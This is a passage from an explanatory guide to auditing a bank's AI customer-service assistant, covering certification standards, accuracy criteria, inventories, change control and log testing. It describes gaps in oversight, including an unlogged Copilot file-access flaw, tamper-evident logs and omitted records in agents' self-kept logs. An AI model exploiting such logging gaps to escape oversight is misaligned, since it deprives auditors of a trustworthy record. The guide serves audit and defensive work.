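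The IIA's framework covers governance, management and internal audit, in line with the three lines model. It helps an internal auditor decide whom to interview and what to ask, but the auditor still needs a requirement to compare the answers with. NIST's profile is more useful for finding gaps in the criteria. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests actions against them. One of these risks is "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated falsehoods. Going through the list, the bank might notice that it had written six criteria on fees and none on privacy. It could also strike out risks that have little to do with a bank's assistant, such as help with chemical weapons.

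### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on the controls of a company that provides services to others. The AICPA publishes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which of the other four to add. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period.

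According to the scope paragraph of one such report, the auditor examined the Verbum Suite of OneMeta, a software company, for the period 1 August to 31 October 2024 and applied only the security criteria. The auditor sought reasonable assurance that OneMeta achieved its service commitments and system requirements under those criteria. A customer could use the report to judge how OneMeta protected its systems in those three months, but not how it protected them afterwards or how well the product worked.

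The bank might receive a SOC 2 report from the company that supplies its model, which could help it decide whether to send customers' messages to that company. Of the SOC 2 criteria, processing integrity comes closest to the quality of answers. It concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. But the auditor examines the controls that should keep processing accurate and doesn't certify what share of replies are correct. SOC 2 reports also vary in quality, which affects how much weight to give them.

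### AIUC-1, step by step

AIUC-1 deals directly with agents. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025. *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the standard, which has more than 50 controls in six domains. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited to audit against the standard.

| Domain | Examples of what the auditor looks for |
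|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Access limits, and safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training on customers' data |
| Security | Attack tests, and defences against messages that trick the agent into breaking its rules |
| Safety | Outside tests for harmful replies, and human review of flagged ones |
| Reliability | Tests for invented answers and unauthorised use of tools |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes and plans for failures |
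| Society | Barriers to using the agent for cyberattacks or against national security |

The route to a certificate has the following steps:

1. The company decides which agents to put forward. Sigman recommends starting with the riskiest, such as those that act most independently or see the most sensitive data.
2. AIUC compares the company's policies, documents, safeguards and tests with the standard and identifies gaps.
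3. The company closes the gaps with AIUC's help.
4. AIUC attacks the agent with scenarios based on real incidents, testing for invented answers, data leaks, unsafe actions and harmful replies.
5. An accredited auditor collects and assesses the evidence. At BSI, for example, this means auditing governance, policies, processes and operational controls.
6. AIUC issues a certificate valid for 12 months. The company must pass technical tests at least every three months to keep it, and a full audit follows each year.

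Sigman estimates that AIUC-1 certification takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from a seller of AI customer service, gives a range of four to ten weeks. AIUC-1's main advantage over an annual examination is its quarterly testing, because models and instructions change often.

Requirement D002 obliges a company to have outside experts test for hallucinations, meaning invented answers, at least every three months. The text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* requires a report on the risks tested, the methods, the findings and the progress of repairs, but sets no maximum hallucination rate. An agent that invents 3% of its answers and one that invents 0.3% could both have the required report.

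Certificate announcements don't fill this gap. KPMG (2026) reported in August that its aIQ Capture platform had earned an AIUC-1 certificate after more than 900 technical tests. That number indicates effort, but a buyer would also want to know how many tests the platform failed, how serious the failures were, and which ones KPMG had fixed.

AIUC leaves the choice of acceptable risk to the organisation. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), describes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company shows that the agent can use only approved tools, within limits on the number or value of transactions, and that it records every use. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report lists the acceptance criteria, findings and repairs, and the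 financial institution decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. This is a good model for the bank, which would still have to choose the figures.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser criticises the standard for not defining "AI agent", which lets the company decide what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. The bank could get a valid certificate for its assistant that leaves out the payment tool, the more dangerous part. Zeltser warns too that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains. But the safety domain also includes outside tests for harmful and out-of-scope replies at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, and a buyer should ask for the results.

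### The insurance business behind AIUC-1

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance makes them careful, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. How much they would lose depends on the contracts. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, media reports describe AIUC as an intermediary that designs and prices the policies, while a licensed insurer pays the claims. AIUC keeps a commission, part of which may depend on the size of the losses. Mindgard sells security testing for AI agents, so it too has a stake in this market.

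The founders' reply is only partly convincing. A commission that shrinks as losses rise rewards careful testing, but ordinary commission grows with each policy sold, and the certificate makes an agent insurable. Insured losses are also a poor measure of harm to customers. If the bank's assistant gives a customer in hardship the wrong deadline and she gives up, nobody files a claim and AIUC loses nothing.

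Another concern is that, in steps 2 to 4, AIUC helps a company close its gaps and then tests the result. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers of AI management systems from this kind of consulting for their clients. The separate auditor provides some protection, but the client chooses and pays that auditor. This doesn't make the test results false, but it is a reason to read the test report as well as the certificate.

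### The pairing with SOC 2, and its proposed revision

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

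The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's general controls and AIUC-1 covers the behaviour of a particular agent. A supplier with strong password controls but an unsafe agent would have trouble with the AIUC-1 part. The reader still has to check that both parts cover the same product and the same months. The AICPA's involvement may also make AIUC-1 more widely accepted, but AIUC still has an interest in selling insurance.

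The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. In *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, Umesh (2026) reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some and add others. Its new "points of focus" cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned data, the disclosure of AI-generated output, training data and automated decisions. Points of focus help an auditor apply a criterion, but under the current rules a company can meet the criterion without satisfying each one.

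The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the revision, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Most of the SOC 2 reports the bank receives in 2027 will therefore probably follow the old criteria. The new topics do not include an error rate for a product's answers. In November the AICPA opened a separate consultation on how companies describe their systems in these reports, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). The description matters because it identifies the system the auditor examined.

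### The EU AI Act

The bank can choose among these standards, but it must follow the law. The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The bank rents its model, but it built the assistant and runs it under its own name, so it is probably both the assistant's provider and its deployer. An auditor who checked only the deployer's duties would miss the provider's duty to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

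Deployers' duties start at different times:

| Applies from | What deployers must do |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Avoid banned practices, such as most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest; inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation |
| 2 December 2027 | Meet the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
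| 2 August 2028 | Meet the same duties for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law, such as toys |

A duty to promote AI literacy among staff also dates from February 2025, but the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, reopened its wording, so the auditor should use the current text. The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties, most of which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. EU negotiators reached political agreement on 7 May 2026, a date also given in *Recertification*, a page from SAIG, which issues personal AI certificates. Guides written before then may still give the old dates.

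Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, use suitable input data where they control it, monitor the system and report serious incidents. They must also keep logs and assign competent people to oversee the system. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them, and organisations that use listed systems to make decisions about people must tell those people that they are doing so.

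Answering questions about fees doesn't make the bank's assistant high-risk. If the bank let it assess whether a customer was creditworthy, that function would be high-risk, and the bank would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The deployer's duties for high-risk systems and this assessment would both become audit criteria when the law applies. But none of the deployer's duties sets a maximum share of wrong answers, so the bank must set one itself.

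### Turning "answers must be accurate" into criteria

The bank's policy requires that the assistant's "answers must be accurate". To make this testable, the bank first decides which wrong answers would do the most damage. It chooses wrong prices, wrong information about payments and wrong advice to customers who complain or can't pay their debts. The figures below are invented, and another bank might reasonably choose others.

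| | Prices | Payments | Complaints and hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Every fee or rate the assistant quotes matches the schedule in force that day and includes all charges the customer would pay | The amount, payee and status it reports match the payment system at that moment | The deadlines, rights and help it describes match the bank's current rules, with nothing left out that applies to the facts the customer gave |
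| Conversations covered | Routine conversations in which it quotes a price | All 18,000 that move money | All 2,000 about complaints or hardship |
| Threshold | At most 2% contain a failure | At most 0.1%, or 18 conversations | At most 1%, or 20 conversations |
| Severity of a failure | Medium, or high if the customer paid more than the quoted price | High | High |
| Evidence | The log and a dated archive of fee schedules | The log and the payment system's records | The log and dated copies of the rules, compared by reviewers who know them |

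Both assistants whose results were disputed earlier fail the price criterion as it is worded. One omitted the fixed charge for withdrawing cash, and the other quoted the old overdraft fee from its document store.

Converting percentages into numbers of conversations helps the bank see what it is accepting. If the assistant quotes a price in 60,000 routine conversations a quarter, the 2% threshold allows wrong prices in 1,200 of them. Managers can lower the threshold if they find that unacceptable. The decision belongs to them or the board, because an auditor who chose the threshold would later be judging the assistant against their own standard. The auditor should still challenge a threshold that looks conveniently lenient, and may decline to use criteria that would mislead the report's readers.

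With a threshold of zero for hardship, which someone at the bank will probably propose, a single error in 2,000 conversations would fail the criterion, and the auditor could confirm a pass only by judging every conversation. After several failed quarters, people might stop paying attention. A threshold of 1% would permit 20 failures, but the bank must still put right each one it finds.

The auditor also writes down how to treat awkward cases. An answer of "about five euros" fails if the fee is 5.90. An answer that was right when given still passes if the fee later changes. "I don't know, I'll pass you to a colleague" isn't inaccurate, so unnecessary hand-overs would need a separate criterion.

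The three criteria also cover less than the sentence they came from. If the assistant gives the wrong opening hours for a branch, it breaks none of them. The auditor can therefore report whether the assistant met the bank's criteria on prices, payments and hardship, but not whether its answers were accurate in general.

Before the quarter begins on 1 April, the bank's head of customer service and the auditor sign and date the list. If the bank raises the price threshold to 3% in May, the auditor reports the result against both figures and gives the date of the change.

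## Setting the scope and checking the documentation

The bank's criteria apply to its customer-service assistant. Before examining it, the auditor needs to know whether the bank runs other AI applications that could do more harm, and which software, people and records belong to the assistant. To find out, the auditor starts with the AI inventory, the organisation's list of the AI applications it runs or plans to run. COSO recommends recording each application's owner, objectives, data sources, model, importance, dependencies, version and change log.

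### Testing the inventory for omissions

If the bank's inventory lists 14 applications, confirming that all 14 exist would not reveal an unlisted fifteenth, so the auditor has to start from records written by people who don't maintain the inventory. Gartner's *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can’t See* (2026) notes that second-line functions such as risk and compliance often maintain the inventory, and advises internal auditors to test its completeness themselves.

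The US Department of Agriculture compiled its inventory of 82 operational AI uses by asking the people in charge of them once a year. In the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), inspectors concluded that they could not verify the list as complete, because it rested on self-reporting alone. An auditor has three other places to look, each with its own blind spots:

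| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, card statements and contracts | Tools that a team pays for | Free tools, and AI inside software bought for another purpose |
| Network traffic | AI websites that staff visit on company devices | Private phones, and what staff did on the sites |
| Interviews and surveys | Which tools people use, and for what | People who don't answer or would rather not say |

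A search of spending records can miss AI that a supplier uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, found that the US tax agency, the IRS, had an AI inventory that omitted the AI its contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they hadn't known that ID.me was using AI. Procurement staff also warned GAO that a keyword search could miss such cases, because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants and may not mention AI. But an official who had tried these searches thought they were feasible. The auditor can improve them by adding the names of known AI products, and can also ask large suppliers directly. Wolters Kluwer's *AI governance auditing explained* (2026) lists customer databases, HR platforms and finance systems as places where AI features may have been added without the buyer noticing.

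Network records can show that staff are using AI tools their organisation has not approved. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 Ontario government employees visited about 400 AI websites, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI site the government had approved, accounted for about 6% of their use of popular generative AI sites. The government could see which sites staff had opened but not whether they had uploaded personal data, which an auditor has to find out by talking to people.

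Internal auditors in Fort Worth, Texas, surveyed 27 departments and interviewed staff for the city's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026). Eighteen departments used AI, five said they did not, and four did not respond. The tools they named included Suno, which generates music, and Replika, a companion chatbot. Some departments listed both "OpenAI" and ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes, so the answers needed cleaning before anyone could count the tools. An auditor should follow up with departments that don't respond, because they may still use AI.

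At the bank, the auditor finds from card statements that the mortgage team has paid for a transcription service since January. The auditor also sees in network traffic that the complaints team visits a public chatbot, and learns in interviews that they paste customers' hardship letters into it to draft replies. The inventory should have had at least 16 entries, and the omissions are themselves a finding.

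The auditor also checks the existing entries for faults. In an IRS inventory that covered 126 uses, GAO found 62 entries with at least one fault. One tool for spotting insider threats, begun in November 2022, did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. Another entry covered a model that the IRS had built to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units now used it to pick taxpayers for ordinary audits, but IRS officials considered this a single use because the goal was similar. GAO wanted separate entries, which seems right because a wrong selection affects different people in each unit. In an earlier review of 20 US agencies' inventories, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

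### Ranking the applications and drawing the boundary

To rank the applications, the auditor considers how badly an error could hurt someone and whether anybody would catch it in time. The auditor can't assume the organisation has already done this. The USDA inspectors picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services, and asked for the department's own reviews of their impact. The department had either not carried out these reviews or not documented them.

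The auditors examine the bank's assistant first because it moves money and advises people who can't pay their debts. The complaints team's chatbot comes second, although few people use it, because the complaint letters contain details of illness and debt and nobody at the bank approved sharing them. The auditors can leave a tool that searches the canteen menu until later.

The auditor then decides what the audit of the assistant will cover. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) recommends reviewing a process from end to end, because information can go wrong between steps. A payment amount passes from the customer's message to the model, then to the payment tool and perhaps to the review desk. The audit therefore covers the whole application, including the payment hold and its reviewers. It excludes the training of the rented model, which the bank cannot inspect, and the bank's general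 ledger, which its financial auditors examine.

The written scope should state what the audit excludes and the period it covers, here 1 April to 30 June. Fort Worth's auditors set a good example for exclusions by leaving out any comparison of free and purchased AI software and naming the later audit that would cover it.

### The documents to request

The standards and laws among the criteria determine which documents the organisation must have. For the assistant, the auditor would request these:

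| Document | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|
| Purpose and prohibited uses | Checks whether people use the assistant for what the bank approved |
| System description | Traces the data through each part and looks for parts missing from the scope |
| Instructions and settings | Compares the approved text, filters and limits with those in operation |
| List of document sources | Checks that every source has an owner and is up to date |
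| Risk and privacy assessments | Looks for a control against each serious failure that the bank foresaw |
| Test reports | Confirms that the tests came before the approval and used the same version |
| Change records | Finds out who requested, tested and approved each change |
| Incident records | Learns which failures have already reached customers, and whether repairs followed |
| Supplier reports | Separates the supplier's responsibilities from the bank's |

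Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to auditors, adds committee minutes and monitoring dashboards. Minutes are particularly useful because people circulate them soon after a meeting, which makes them awkward to rewrite. If a risk assessment is dated 3 March but doesn't appear in the minutes of the 10 March meeting where the committee supposedly discussed it, the auditor should ask when it was really written.

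COSO recommends documentation in proportion to an application's significance, so a small application such as a staff search tool might need only two pages to cover all nine subjects.

### Comparing the documents with the running application

The most important test compares the assistant that the bank approved with the one that customers actually use. As *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the model named in compliance documents may differ from the one in service, which weakens the link between the published evaluations and the deployed system. The auditor can proceed as follows:

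1. Take the model version, instructions, tools and permissions from the approval record.
2. Export the same items from the live system, or watch an administrator do it. A screenshot from the product team could come from a test system.
3. Compare them item by item, using software to compare the instructions character by character.
4. Obtain the history of the settings, and the model version recorded in the log for each day of the period.
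5. Look for a change record, with a test and an approval, behind every difference.

Step 4 catches changes that someone reversed before the auditor arrived. On 30 June the bank's payment hold is on, as documented, and only the history shows that a duty manager switched it off on two Sundays. Asking the assistant which model it runs on cannot replace any of these steps, because language models often get their own version wrong.

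The auditor's comparison for the bank looks like this:

| Item | Approved on 12 March | Running on 30 June | Change record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | February version | May version, since 18 May | None |
| Instructions | Text 14 | Text 15, since 2 June | Complete |
| Tools | Look up balance, block card, prepare payment | The same | Not needed |
| Permissions | Read the customer's address | Read and change the address | None |

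The extra permission is a finding even though none of the three tools uses it. If someone later connected a tool that used it, a fraudster might get the assistant to send a new bank card to the wrong house. The changed instructions are not a finding, because the bank tested and approved them.

Change control is the process of requesting, testing, approving and recording a change before it takes effect. The auditor traces change records to the live system to find approved changes that were never made, and traces the live system back to the records to find changes that nobody approved, which are usually more dangerous. COSO says the process should cover instructions, thresholds and document stores as well as software, and that different people should configure the settings and approve the outputs.

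### When the supplier changes the model

The bank's product team is puzzled by the result for the model, because nobody on the team changed it. The explanation is a setting. Microsoft, for example, lets customers choose an update policy for each standard deployment, meaning each configured connection to a model:

- with automatic upgrades off, the version stays the same until the customer changes it, but the deployment stops working when Microsoft retires the model;
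- the deployment can upgrade as soon as a new default version becomes available;
- it can upgrade when the current version expires.

Customers don't always know what they have chosen. In *Azure Open AI model update*, a March 2026 post on Microsoft's support forum, Chalaba (2026) asked whether, under the second setting, a model due to retire that October would be updated at retirement or earlier, and whether there was an exact date.

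The bank's supplier offers similar settings, and the bank had left its deployment on the second. On 18 May the supplier made a new version of the model the default. The bank had tested only the old version, but by 30 June the new one had handled about 97,000 of the quarter's 200,000 conversations, including about 8,700 that moved money.

The finding stands even though the new model may well be better, because the bank didn't know which model it was running and had no evidence about how it behaved. The fault is in the design of the control, since the bank's change process begins when an employee files a request and no employee had a reason to file one. The auditor also notes the date of the switch, so that a sample of conversations can cover both versions.

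COSO recommends reassessing the risks before a supplier's change affects operations. The bank could turn off automatic upgrades, test each new version beside the old one, and switch before the supplier retires the old one. If the bank then forgets the retirement date, its assistant will return errors. Microsoft's retirement notices for its government cloud include emails to the subscription's owners and contributors. An auditor should find out who at the bank receives such emails and whether those people still work there.

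Software can also detect changes. Turbot's *Control* documentation describes a check that compares a deployment's model version with the required one, raises an alarm if they differ, and can restore the required version. It warns customers to turn off Microsoft's automatic upgrades first, or the two mechanisms will keep reversing each other's changes.

All these checks depend on the supplier labelling its versions truthfully. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that queries models every hour and looks for shifts in the probabilities they assign to words. The researchers flagged 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to be more stable. The researchers could not confirm the changes because they had no record of the true ones to check against. Two of the providers they contacted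 declined to share details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

A shift in a model's answers doesn't prove that the supplier swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that honest providers also change sampling settings and default instructions without documenting it. Its method corrects for shifts that affect all the responses, then counts the responses that still look improbable for the advertised model. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares the tools a model picks in test situations with those picked by a trusted reference copy, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models it evaluated. A bank that rents a closed model can get such a copy only through the supplier itself. For most audits, it is more realistic for the bank to have a contract that requires notice of changes and to ask the model the same set of questions every week.

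### Reading a supplier's evidence

Suppliers send customers many documents. Wolters Kluwer suggests asking for risk assessments, SOC reports, summaries of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and notes on model versions. Each document covers something different, and the auditor has to check what it leaves out.

Suppose the bank's supplier provides a SOC 2 Type 2 report on its API for 1 October to 31 March, a period that ends the day before the audited quarter begins. The supplier can add a letter stating that its controls haven't changed since, but this is management's own statement and no auditor has tested it. The report also excludes the cloud company that hosts the models, so the bank needs separate evidence about that company. Finally, the report lists controls that the supplier expects its customers to operate, including choosing an update policy and reviewing notices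 of new versions. The bank did neither, so it can't use the report to blame the supplier for what happened on 18 May.

Model documentation describes the developer's own tests of a particular version. The bank's file contains the document for the February version, which is of little use for assessing the May version. Neither version's document covers the bank's instructions or tools. For a certificate, the auditor checks the expiry date, the issuer and whether the scope includes the service that the bank buys.

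The Ontario audit shows what happens when buyers collect these documents without examining them closely. A provincial agency approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which write medical notes from recorded consultations. All 20 declared that they maintained the necessary documents, but 11 had submitted no outside audit report or security certificate. When suppliers did submit a SOC 2 report, the evaluators checked whether it was on time and noted exceptions, but not whether it covered controls for AI risks. In a separate purchase of a facial recognition service for verifying identities, the supplier's own test report described its test group of 214 people as "too small", but the ministry never challenged it.

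### Signs of weak documentation

It is an obvious warning sign if all the documents date from the two weeks after the audit was announced. The file history may show that one person created the risk assessment, the system description and the incident procedure on the same afternoon. Someone who backdates documents more carefully can still make mistakes, such as naming the model introduced in May in an assessment dated March. Documents written late may describe the current assistant accurately, but they are not evidence that anyone followed them in April.

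An inventory probably omits tools that staff chose for themselves if every entry has a purchase order, or if there are no entries for departments whose work is mostly writing.

An approval with no test attached is worse, because it looks like a working control. The auditor opens the test report behind each approval and checks its date and version. Sometimes the link leads to an empty folder, or the report is dated after the approval it was meant to support. At the Department of Agriculture, 73 of the 82 AI uses had gone into operation without the required authorisation, and two of the nine authorised ones lacked required documents.

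Employees can also break the rules without knowing it if an outdated policy is still available. Fort Worth replaced its 2023 AI policy in December 2025, but its auditors found that employees could still access the old one in February 2026.

Managers' confidence is a poor guide to audit readiness. In a survey of more than 500 US enterprise leaders, reported in Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026), 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today, while 27% called their AI governance programme fully mature. The press release from Schellman (2026), which sells such audits, presented the 27% as the share that "actually are" ready. But both figures are respondents' unaudited opinions of their own organisations.

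## Testing the logs

The auditor used the assistant's log to count the 36 payments that skipped review and to date the unapproved model change to 18 May. The sample of conversations will come from the same log, so it can't include any that the log lacks. Before relying on the log any further, the auditor needs to know what it contains and what has gone missing.

### What a record must contain

An auditor should be able to reconstruct a conversation months later without asking the people who built the assistant. The table shows the record of an invented conversation, with summaries in place of the full messages that the log would hold.

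| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conversation and user | Conversation 48213, customer K-7731, phone app |
| Time | 9 June 2026, 14:02:11 to 14:07:50 |
| Input | Asks what an overdraft costs per month, then asks to send 1,200 euros to a new payee, then asks for a human |
| Model | May version |
| Instructions | Text 15 |
| Documents retrieved | Fee schedule of 1 January, page 3 |
| Tools called | Look up balance (succeeded); prepare payment P-90177, 1,200 euros (held for review) |
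| Filter decisions | Let all three incoming messages and all three replies through |
| Output | Quotes an overdraft fee of 9 euros, reports that the payment awaits approval, announces a hand-over |
| Hand-over | Requested 14:07:41; contact-centre employee 212 took over at 14:10:05 |
| Payment review | Reviewer 17 approved P-90177 at 14:31:20 |

The bank had raised the overdraft fee to 12 euros in April, so the answer was wrong. The auditor can see from the record that the assistant retrieved the January schedule. Without the entry for documents, the auditor couldn't tell whether the wrong fee came from an outdated file or the model had made it up. The auditor can also use the payment number to look up the payment in the bank's payment system, which the product team doesn't run.

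Logs are most likely to lack the information in the last two rows, because it concerns people. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough for high-risk work, since many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check something. OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software, similarly requires that when an AI system initiates a security-critical action, the log record who approved it, when, with what details and with what outcome (quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, 2026).

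### Completeness

The bank's AI supplier charges for every call to the model, and its invoices for the quarter cover 1,000,000 calls. The log contains 988,000. The invoices are a good comparison because the product team can't edit them and the supplier has a financial reason to count every call.

A gap of 1.2% sounds harmless. But the assistant makes about five calls per conversation, so the missing 12,000 calls could be 2,400 whole conversations, which is more than all 2,000 about complaints and hardship. What matters is where the gap lies. The auditor asks the supplier for a breakdown by hour and finds this:

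| Period | Calls billed | Calls logged | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mornings in May when card payments failed | 24,000 | 14,400 | 9,600 (40%) |
| Rest of the quarter | 976,000 | 973,600 | 2,400 (0.25%) |

Most of the 2,400 are requests that were retried automatically, which the supplier bills twice and the application logs once. The 9,600 really are missing from the log. So many customers whose cards had stopped working contacted the assistant on those mornings that the logging software couldn't keep up.

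Busy periods are a sensible place to look first. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a paper on software that allows or blocks agents' actions, observes that complete records are hardest to keep when a system is under stress. In measurements for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. Those percentages come from one prototype and are little guide to how a bank's database would perform, but the bank's engineers should be able to show that they have tested it with many conversations at once.

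If the bank can't recover the records from a backup, the auditor reports the loss as a finding and as a limit on the other conclusions. The payments criterion allows 18 failures a quarter, and nobody can say how many occurred on those two mornings. In future, the bank could also block the assistant from preparing a payment whenever it can't write the record, while still letting it tell people when the branches open.

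Equal totals wouldn't have shown that the log was accurate, because 5,000 missing records and 5,000 duplicates cancel out. If entries in both the log and the payment system carry a reference number, the auditor matches them one by one in both directions. *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that agent software keeps about itself, used the same method. A payment that appears in the payment system but not in the log points to an omission. One that appears only in the log may be a false record, or a payment that the assistant prepared but the bank never sent.

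The supplier doesn't charge for messages that a filter stops before they reach the model, so its invoices omit them. The auditor needs another source for those conversations, such as the web server's count of chat sessions.

### Traceability

Matching counts show that records exist, but not that they are accurate. To test traceability, the auditor holds 50 conversations with the assistant over two weeks, on the website and in the app, without telling the product team, and notes what happened in each. The auditor asks about fees in some and asks for a human in others, and also triggers filters and moves a few euros between test accounts. The auditor later looks for each conversation in the log and compares every field with the notes. Afterwards, the bank gets a list of the test conversations so that it can leave them out of its statistics.

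If the log contains all 50 planted conversations, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses no more than 5.8% of conversations. A log that lost 5.8% at random would still have about a 5% chance (0.942^50) of containing all 50. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 planted conversations, all of them found, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. The calculation also assumes that planted conversations are as likely to be lost as customers' conversations. At this bank, 50 conversations planted on quiet afternoons would probably all have been in the log, despite the 40% loss on the two bad mornings.

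If one of the 50 is missing, the upper limit rises to about 9%. The missing conversation is more useful to the auditor than the new percentage, because the auditor knows exactly what the record should have contained and can trace the conversation through the software to the point where it disappeared.

A record can also be missing an important step. In 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman told Microsoft that its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, could open and summarise a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, but reportedly chose not to notify customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) mentions no specific harm, but a company that checked the log to see who had read a confidential file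 could have got the wrong answer. An auditor might have found the gap by asking Copilot about a known file and then searching the log for it, but only if the request was of the kind that went unrecorded.

To test the log for April to June, the auditor can start with complaint letters and customers' screenshots, which are good evidence that a conversation took place, and look for those conversations in the log. The auditor can no longer plant anything in that quarter because it has ended.

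### Integrity

Anyone who can edit the log could make the 36 payments look approved, so the auditor checks who can edit it, and particularly whether the product team or the duty manager who switched off the payment hold can. Reading the log carefully is a poor substitute for this check. In *Hearsay*, the best reader noticed only half of the alterations to the records, and a panel of people noticed a third.

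A hash chain makes edits to a log easier to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text, and changing a single character produces a different one. In a hash chain, each record contains the fingerprint of the record before it. If someone changes record 500 from "released without approval" to "approved", its fingerprint changes, but record 501 still contains the old one, and a program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch. To hide the edit, the forger has to correct record 501 as well, which changes that record's fingerprint, and so on to the end of the log.

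Software can do all of that quickly, so the chain alone doesn't stop somebody who controls the whole log. The bank should send the latest fingerprint, perhaps every hour, to someone outside the product team, such as internal audit or a timestamping service. A rewritten log won't match the outside copy. *No Decision Without a Record* explains that a chain that has lost its newest records still verifies, because the remaining links are intact. An auditor who holds a later fingerprint can also see that the log ends too early.

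A fingerprint cannot show that the software failed to write a record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with agent software that kept a hash-chained log about itself. The chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and false entries that the researchers had introduced, while a log outside the software flagged all 28. *Hearsay* covers sixteen agent frameworks in actual use and reports no such outside log in any of them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a recorder that reveals tampering, lists completeness as a non-goal. Even if a supplier advertises a tamper-proof log, the auditor still has to compare it with the invoices.

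### A proposed audit trail

A conversation log shows which model version answered a customer, but usually not who approved that version. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping both kinds of record together. In one of its examples, a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage, and the bank's underwriters later tell the customer that it doesn't suit their income. Investigators at the bank need to know which model, instructions and settings were live on the day of the recommendation and who had approved them, but many organisations keep this information in separate tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

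The proposed system has three layers:

- **Capture.** Small programs inside the existing tools report events, such as a finished evaluation, a changed setting or a triggered filter. People enter their decisions in the same format, including approvals and temporary exemptions from a control, with a name, a reason and the scope.
- **Store.** The events go into a file to which software can only add, and a hash chain connects them.
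- **Use.** Auditors verify the chain, pull out everything that happened to one model or deployment, and export what they need. The system can record these exports too.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version in Python. It attaches to a training script with a few lines of code and records requests to a running model. A risk officer can enter an approval through a separate tool without changing the application's code. Another function recalculates the chain and reports where the first mismatch occurs.

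The demonstration is fair evidence that such a trail needs little extra code, but it doesn't measure how many events get lost under heavy use. Ojewale and colleagues leave the question of how auditors would work with the trail to future research. They also write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated it. That claim is too strong for a chain without an outside copy, because someone could delete the newest records and the replay wouldn't reveal it.

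If a program had reported the supplier's change, the trail at the invented bank would have shown the approval of 12 March and the new model of 18 May on one timeline, with no approval in between. The trail would not have replaced the conversation log, because by default the demonstration can store fingerprints of requests and replies instead of their text, and nobody can judge from a fingerprint whether the assistant quoted the right fee.

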